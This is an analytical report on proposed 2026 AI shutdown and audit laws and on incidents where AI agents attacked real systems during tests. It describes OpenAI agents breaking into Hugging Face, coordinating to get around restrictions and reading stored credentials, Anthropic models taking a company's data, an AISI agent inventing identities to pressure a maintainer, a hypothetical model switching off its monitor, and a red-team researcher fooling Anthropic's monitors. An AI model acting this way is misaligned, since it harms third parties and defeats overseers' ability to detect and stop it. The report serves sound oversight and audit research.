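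Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration is thus already acting without a statute. By passing MONITOR, Congress would add, among other things, a fixed procedure and limits on what officials may demand.

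Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

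The draft would also let the government intervene earlier in development than the other two bills would. The Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits could restrain a company months before it had a finished model to block. But limiting the growth of capabilities would require measuring it, which is hard now that Anthropic's models have outgrown its clearest tests.

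In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the Kill Switch Act's condition, this one would let the Secretary act before a model does anything, provided there was convincing evidence of what it was about to do.

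That evidence would arrive late. The Secretary could use the emergency power to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely largely on existing voluntary tests and what companies chose to disclose. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

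### Who has to go to court

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws and create a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

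The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By 14 September they had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft to members of Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web, that draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would let the government block a model first and leave the company to sue. If a case took a month, a company whose model was wrongly blocked would lose a month of sales under the Senate draft, while under Anthropic's draft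 the public would be exposed to a month of risk if the government was right about the model.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the court. In the earlier invented example, a 1% chance of a failure that would cost other people $20 billion was easily enough to justify a suspension, but hardly any judge would call a 1% chance imminent. The test would allow a suspension if a model were already attacking hospitals, but not in most cases where a company and the public disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

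Anthropic's published framework, discussed in the previous section, would give the government more power, allowing temporary emergency measures before a court rules and lawsuits without an imminent disaster. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. That is plausible, since in June the administration had restricted two Anthropic models through export controls, which do not require persuading a judge that a catastrophe is near. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough".

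Claims Journal reported that on 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's existing unfair-competition laws, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models.

### California's emergency orders

California moved from disclosure towards a power to stop AI systems in less than three months. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024. He revived the idea on 18 September 2026, as Kuang noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state officials to report by 16 November on whether frontier models should have a kill switch that an independent verification organization (IVO) would test continually. The order also moved the deadline for the state's IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027.

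Continuous testing of the switch addresses a risk that most of the federal debate overlooks. A company could build a shutdown procedure, change its systems many times over the next year, and discover in an emergency that the procedure no longer worked. The faults that disabled Anthropic's filters for its contractors and METR's login page lasted because nobody noticed that a safeguard had stopped running. A shutdown switch is even easier to neglect because nobody uses it in normal operation.

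The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California published as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

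Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan turned much of this into a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes it as a stronger version of SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large developers. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Those orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

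The power to order disclosure would have helped Casar, who could not make Anthropic hand over its logs. The power to suspend training also matters, because a company could otherwise withdraw a dangerous model from customers and keep building a stronger version.

AB 1 is also much faster than the Kill Switch Act. A developer would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, instead of 15 days. The bill would expand the definition of an incident to include the kinds of loss of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of those events, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Early reports would often get details wrong, since Anthropic took months to work out what had happened in its own break-ins. But a rough account the same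 day is more useful to an official deciding whether to suspend a model than an accurate one two weeks later.

The bill defines large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A company with no sales can therefore qualify, which avoids the problem with the Kill Switch Act's use of revenue. A state order would also have a wide reach, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, by the governor's count.

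A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, addresses the pace of development. Developers would publish independently verified monthly figures showing how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research and set a minimum share for reducing risk. It could also delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, so an order based on it would be relatively simple to write and check. But a company might make its research more efficient and gain dangerous capabilities while staying within the limit.

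A separate Senate package goes further by proposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, KTVU reports in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

thezvi endorsed both AB 1 and SB 27 the day after their introduction, though for AB 1 he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. Of SB 27 he wrote that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. His change of mind is about urgency, and it leaves the old worry about how well officials would use the power where it was.

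Congress could still block state laws on the development of AI models. The draft Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Newsweek, and the Senate draft would have a similar effect.

### Where the texts agree and where they differ

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Federal bills from 2026 lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

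| Text | Who may order | What has to happen first | What the order can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | Reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, sometimes the AI Office | A breach of the Act, or a danger despite compliance | Correct, restrict, withdraw or recall the system | Law; the Commission has proposed delaying many of the duties |
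| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | Anything from suspending an account to a shutdown | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department regulator | A finding that the model is dangerous | Block the model | Revised bill; Obernolte not a sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Nothing; the company needs approval | Refuse release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
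| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce, with limits set by the department's evaluation centre | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one in an emergency | Block release, halt a model, limit the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Block release | No text by 14 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Block the model | Leaked 16 October 2026; Anthropic plans to revise it |
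| California's AB 1 | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | Suspend training, use or release; compel disclosure | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

None of these laws and bills gives auditors or evaluators the power to stop an AI system. An official or a judge holds that power, and outside experts supply evidence. The American laws and bills focus on the largest developers and on extreme harm. None of the measures can bring back weights that a developer has already published, but a rule that applies before release could keep a dangerous model's weights from getting out.

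To see how these laws and bills differ, suppose a developer's staff have been using an unreleased model to write code and find that it has been switching off the program that monitors it. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the company wants to keep using the model while its staff look for the cause.

If a monitor were disabled on a model that a company uses only internally, the company's lawyers in the EU would question whether the AI Act covers the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to stop using the model, provided that the bill covers models a company doesn't sell and that the staff were not running a structured test. But the company would have 15 days before it had to tell anyone. The MONITOR Act requires approval at release, so its licence would do little about a model used only internally. Anthropic's draft would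 require the government to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which a disabled monitor does not show by itself.

The SAFE AI Act and AB 1 would come closest to addressing the case as it happened. Both would put evaluators inside the company, where they might hear about the monitor from the engineers who found the problem. Under AB 1, if the event counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it within a day, and the state could suspend the model's use or the training of its successor. Both would depend on the evaluators understanding what they saw, and on officials deciding well within days about a fault the company could not yet explain.

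## Do companies' own controls catch failures in time?

In the summer of 2026, two companies and a government laboratory published accounts of AI agents that attacked real computer systems during tests. These accounts are the best public evidence on whether operators notice failures and act before they harm anyone else.

The most detailed account comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives many of the events to the minute, so readers can ask what the company's staff knew at each step and who could have stopped the run.

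### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

| Date | What happened | Control | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent trading messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | Staff noticed, but the leaders of incident response did not learn what it meant | OpenAI names nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | The alert worked | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
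| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led responders to an internal software service that agents had taken over | The alert worked | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | New restrictions, which agents had got around by the next day | OpenAI names nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No alert at OpenAI | Hugging Face's security team stopped the activity on its own systems |
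| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network | The alert worked | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, contained them, and told Hugging Face and then the public | Incident response | OpenAI |

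Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, identify several missed chances from late May onwards. OpenAI largely agrees, conceding in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, OpenAI writes "should" instead of "could".

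### The sighting in May and the alert in June

In May, while the agents were still in training, a team saw one of them reach the internet but did not trigger a wider response. OpenAI is now writing rules for when teams must report such incidents to specialists, which suggests that it had no clear rules at the time. A yearly audit would probably have missed the incident because the team had not passed it on, though an evaluator working alongside the team might have heard about it. No authority could have ordered a stop, because none knew about the incident.

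On 27 June the monitoring worked. Responders found the right evaluation and saw that its agents were using the software service to pass messages. On-call staff then advised letting the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no employee's reasoning. The outside researchers OpenAI invited could not provide that reasoning, because the terms of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. The reasoning may still come out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

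The usual argument about incentives explains this decision poorly, because halting one evaluation would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay without affecting any customers. Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that. It seems more likely that the staff misjudged what they were seeing.

An outsider on site with the right to insist on a pause would have had two weeks to use it before the intrusion began on 11 July. A regulator waiting for a written report might not have received it until after that date. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, counted from 27 June, would have fallen on 12 July. California's AB 1 would have required a report within a day if the alert had counted as a critical safety incident.

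Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts the on-call staff had correctly dismissed that month, so it is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight.

### The restart on 7 July

Staff responded competently on 5 July. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they had found and told the vendor. But responders had already identified the message board on 27 June, and eight days later the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not know about it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees this kind of risk, but nothing in the published timeline indicates that the committee heard of either alert before the tests resumed.

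OpenAI repaired the software without finding out why its agents kept attacking it, and it made a similar mistake later in the month. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in "primarily as a security issue". Engineers who see a security issue look for the vulnerability. If they had seen a problem with the models' behaviour, they would have expected the agents to look for another vulnerability, which the agents did.

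The restart is the decision in the table that an outside reviewer would most plausibly have changed. A reviewer who had to approve it would have asked how the agents came to be working together, and the answer led back to the sighting in May. A separate safety team inside the company might have done as well, provided it had a veto and the records from June. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

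### Who noticed the intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, without OpenAI's knowledge, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. On 16 July Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions" in a blog post, Fortune (2026) reports. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

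OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and only because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI. In the hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved.

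Periodic audits are too slow to catch an attack this fast, and no one can order a system stopped without knowing who operates it. Sharing information faster might have helped. Hugging Face's records of the attack contained the name of an OpenAI server, so a public body that received technical reports from attacked companies could have asked OpenAI about it before 20 July.

Once OpenAI knew, an official order would have added little, because the company was already shutting things down. Staff reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A regulator who ordered a shutdown would depend on the same company inventory of running models.

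### A monitor that was switched off

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents in time. It uses AI models to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, and flag signs of cheating or evasion. Before July, the company ran this monitoring on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

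That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they should be expected to do well on this case, and the next failure may look different. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

The more important remedy may therefore be a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In late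 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

These changes are sensible, but the company can relax any of them. Checking that they remain in force is an ordinary audit task. An auditor could ask for a list of every place where powerful models run, mark where the monitor is on, and compare the times of alerts and pauses. The same list in April would have shown that nobody was watching the hacking tests.

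### What OpenAI's defence shows about deployed products

OpenAI stresses that these models were running with reduced safeguards, as such tests require, unlike the models its customers use. In its public products, classifiers block dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the model, and OpenAI says those classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. In experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

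This is a fair answer to the charge that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could have set off the same attack. OpenAI also reports no effect on customer data or its products. The incident is weak evidence about the safety of a public chatbot.

But the defence covers less than it seems to, because the behaviour began during an ordinary task, not a hacking one. On 8 May an agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the software service to reach the internet. A classifier that screens out hacking requests would not be expected to block a request to complete a spreadsheet, and a hospital agent that cannot open a patient's file is in a similar position. The product's instructions and the reviewing model might still have prevented harm, but OpenAI tested them on the hacking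 tasks, and customers have to choose to use the reviewing model.

The number of agents also matters. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* reports that about 700 agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026). A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven if it carried over directly, which it may not.

Safeguards also protect people only where they are running, as Anthropic's contractor gap showed. The model that did most of the damage at OpenAI was internal, so commercial safeguards would not have applied to it by default. The evidence against relying on internal controls is therefore strongest for models that companies test and use in-house, which are also the models outsiders see least.

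### Failures in outsiders' test environments

The break-ins that Anthropic reported on 30 July took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither had noticed that the machines were online. In one case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

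Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It halted its cyber evaluations that day and, after going through 141,006 runs, had identified all three cases by the next. Evidence of the earliest case had been in the transcripts since April, but Anthropic did not find it until it searched. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic later admitted that its spring programme of security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had watched some high-risk tests live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

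The fourth case, from January, gives more support to outside review. No outsider spotted the incident, but Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. An earlier review was less effective. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model a few weeks later, it noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed. METR reasonably suspected there was more, but its review was not deep enough to confirm this.

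On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

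AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. It concedes that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its own agents had done. When AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Its staff had clearer evidence than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June, because they could see malicious code on a public website.

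Expert outsiders can overlook the same problems as the companies they test, so these cases don't support moving dangerous testing from companies to independent laboratories. Letting outsiders read a company's records is different, because it doesn't involve running a model on an unfamiliar machine. But an auditor from either of these organisations might not have thought to ask in the spring whether anyone was watching the evaluations.

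AISI's case is also the clearest one in which a stop order could have helped. An order on 22 July suspending all hacking tests by agents with any route to the internet would have prevented the attacks by AISI's agents. Anthropic stopped its own tests the next day without being told to, but AISI did not. The order would have had to cover a government's own laboratory, and an American agency could not have bound a British laboratory.

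### Quiet successes and undetected failures

Monitoring did not stop the agents before they reached an outsider in any of these cases. This partly reflects which cases become public. If a monitor had halted the OpenAI agents on 8 July, there would have been no victim, and quite possibly nobody would have reported the incident.

Companies have nonetheless reported some successes. During its spring freeze on changes to training environments, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults such as rewarding cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed in training, but gives no number. Both claims are hard to check. Anthropic adds that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct software warnings about training environments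 as false alarms, which resembles what happened at OpenAI in June, when a person also dismissed a software warning.

Failures can also stay hidden, as the January incident did for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Public databases cannot correct for hidden failures, because they depend on what companies disclose. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a 1 September entry in an international incident monitor, places the break-ins between April and July. Anthropic disclosed the January case eight days after that entry.

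The published rates also don't help much in judging whether companies catch failures in time, because they measure how often agents misbehaved, not how often somebody caught them. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of twelve, under very different conditions.

The record shows that a leading company's controls cannot be relied on to catch a serious failure in time. OpenAI had three warnings and Anthropic had months of transcripts, yet neither caught its failure in time. We cannot tell from the record whether such controls catch half of all serious failures or 99 per cent, and the case for outside powers is much stronger if they catch only half.

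### Incident data that would settle the point

METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the worst in depth, The Decoder reports. METR says it has documented dozens of such incidents across the major companies. To show whether companies' controls catch failures in time, a log would also have to include the failures that controls caught early. For each event, it would need to record when the first sign appeared, when somebody understood it and when the activity stopped. It should also record who noticed first (a monitor, an employee, a victim or an outsider) and who decided what to do.

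Such a log would still omit whatever the company missed. Auditors can estimate how many incidents that is with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company logs 40 serious incidents in a year. Auditors search the same transcripts without seeing the log and find 30, of which 20 are in the log. The company caught two thirds of the incidents the auditors found. If it caught two thirds of all incidents, the total is about 60, and it missed about 20, including some the auditors also missed. The estimate of missed incidents will be too low if both sides search with similar AI models, because the models will tend to overlook the same things.

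Drills would show sooner whether companies' own controls catch failures in time. Testers could plant a harmless imitation of the behaviour seen in May in a few hundred runs, then measure how many the monitors flagged, how long staff took to respond, and whether they stopped the run. OpenAI plans automated probes to check that its detection works, but testing the software alone would not have exposed the mistake of 27 June. To expose a mistake like that, a drill has to include the people on call, without warning them.

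## How much must an outside auditor see?

An auditor needs access to transcripts and staff that customers cannot reach in order to estimate how many incidents a company missed or to run a drill on its on-call staff. The Illinois law entitles auditors to whatever is "reasonably necessary" but names only a few of the materials, so each company and its auditor will have to agree on the rest. Companies have good reasons to prefer a short list, and how much that would weaken an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

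### What each kind of access can show

An outsider could have seven main kinds of access to the company that runs the hospital agent. In the table, activations are the values a model computes internally while it handles a request, and a reasoning trace is its chain of thought.

| Access | What an auditor could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | How often the agent misses an allergy in invented records | What it does on real wards |
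| The model with its safeguards off | What it could do if a filter failed | How often filters fail |
| Reasoning traces | Whether it noticed the allergy and left it out anyway | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and activations | Signs of deception that the text doesn't show | What the company and the hospitals did with the agent |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded skipping the warnings | How the finished agent acts in new situations |
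| Logs of use, including internal use | What the agent actually did, and which monitors were on | Events that nobody logged |
| Staff interviews | Why the product team dismissed the rejected drafts | Whatever staff never knew or won't say |

More access to the model does not make up for a lack of access to the company. An auditor with Anthropic's weights would still have missed the contractor gap, because it was in a setting outside the model.

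### Whether queries are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system. Queries give concrete evidence about that system, work whatever its internal design, and let an auditor test situations that haven't come up yet. They also carry less risk for the company than deeper access. The paper says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the company sends the auditor's queries to the version its customers use and the model responds to auditors as it does to other users.

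The argument that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access can query a system but not examine its internal workings. An auditor with access to those workings can study them, design stronger attacks on the system's safeguards, and fine-tune the system (train it a little further) to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

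Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much the extra access helps. They used small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for the auditor. Each probe had a fixed amount of access to the model (from its answers alone to its inner layers), data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power (the size of the probe). They trained probes with every combination of these resources and compared the scores. When two combinations scored the same, an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of another.

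They tried this on three tasks, and access mattered very differently in each.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which anyone can collect.

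In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Each probe was scored on how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final answers, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw numerical output, before it was converted to a yes or no, raised the score by 0.08 on average, and access to the inner layers raised it by about another 0.11. More queries alone would therefore not help an auditor who suspects a company of cheating in this way and sees only final answers.

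The third task was to spot lies by four open language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' inner layers, the score was 0.90. Access to one inner layer raised it to 0.98, and to 0.92 even with only 100 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could give the auditor nearly all of the benefit by opening a small part of the model.

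But those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and in one setting some probes did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data. Real auditors often don't know what kind of deception they are looking for, so 0.67 may be the more realistic figure.

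Goyal and colleagues used small artificial classifiers for two of the tasks and did not vary access to training records, logs or staff. Their results support choosing an auditor's access to fit the question, but they cannot show how much of a company the auditor has to see.

### How many runs an auditor needs

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000. If the hospital agent handled a million orders a year, that would be about 100 dangerous orders. The chance that any one run is clean is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor must bring the chance of an all-clean sample down to 5%:

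*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Dividing three by the rate gives a quick approximation. The calculation also works in reverse. If an auditor reads 1,300 random runs and all are clean, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 0.23%, or one run in 434. A rate of one in 1,000 would still be quite possible.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor samples runs at random from the relevant ones, that every run carries the same risk, that runs do not influence one another, and that the auditor always recognises the behaviour when it appears. An auditor who recognises it only half the time needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000. The assumption that runs do not influence one another failed badly at OpenAI in July, when agents recruited one another through a shared message board. When failures cluster like this, a random sample of the same size is more likely to miss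 them all.

Searching every log can catch rare incidents that a random sample would probably miss. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs by going through the whole collection. An auditor who read 1,300 of those runs at random would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the six. To search the whole collection as Anthropic did, an outside auditor would need access to all the logs and enough computing power to read them.

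### Models that recognise tests

The sums also depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real run out of 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in testing falls to one in 10,000. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests would expect a 95% chance of catching the behaviour, but the real chance is about 26%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor will never catch it, however many tests they run.

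METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied partly on artificial scenarios, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. METR objected that Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognized these scenarios as artificial. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use is valuable evidence because it isn't staged, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model to the public.

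Test awareness can also make models behave worse. In Anthropic's break-ins, models attacked real computers while thinking they were probably in a simulation. An auditor therefore can't just raise every test result by some safety factor.

Deeper access lets an auditor read a model's reasoning traces and usage logs. The traces sometimes show the model noting that it is probably in a test, but METR drew on outside work reporting that Opus 4.6 could behave deceptively without mentioning it in its reasoning. Logs are more useful because the auditor can compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

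### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside assessment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and shared private information about how their staff used AI agents. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

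METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try something harmful, and whether the companies' monitoring would stop them. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. It also collected incidents, some reported privately by the companies. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

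METR could not have reached the reassuring half of that conclusion by querying the models alone. The companies gave METR details of their models' architecture, which showed that none of the top models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads the reasoning is therefore likely to notice a complicated plot. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable, but checking that would require training records.

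As part of the study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Anthropic could read a model's reasoning, but it was not reading the researcher's notes, which were the equivalent in this test. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if the company had been reading those notes.

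METR's findings covered February and March, and METR described the quality of monitoring as variable. The findings therefore don't conflict with what happened in July, when OpenAI was not running that kind of monitor on its hacking tests.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After that attack, OpenAI let three researchers work on its premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why.

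At first, the investigators had only limited access. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also gave them the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. METR picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

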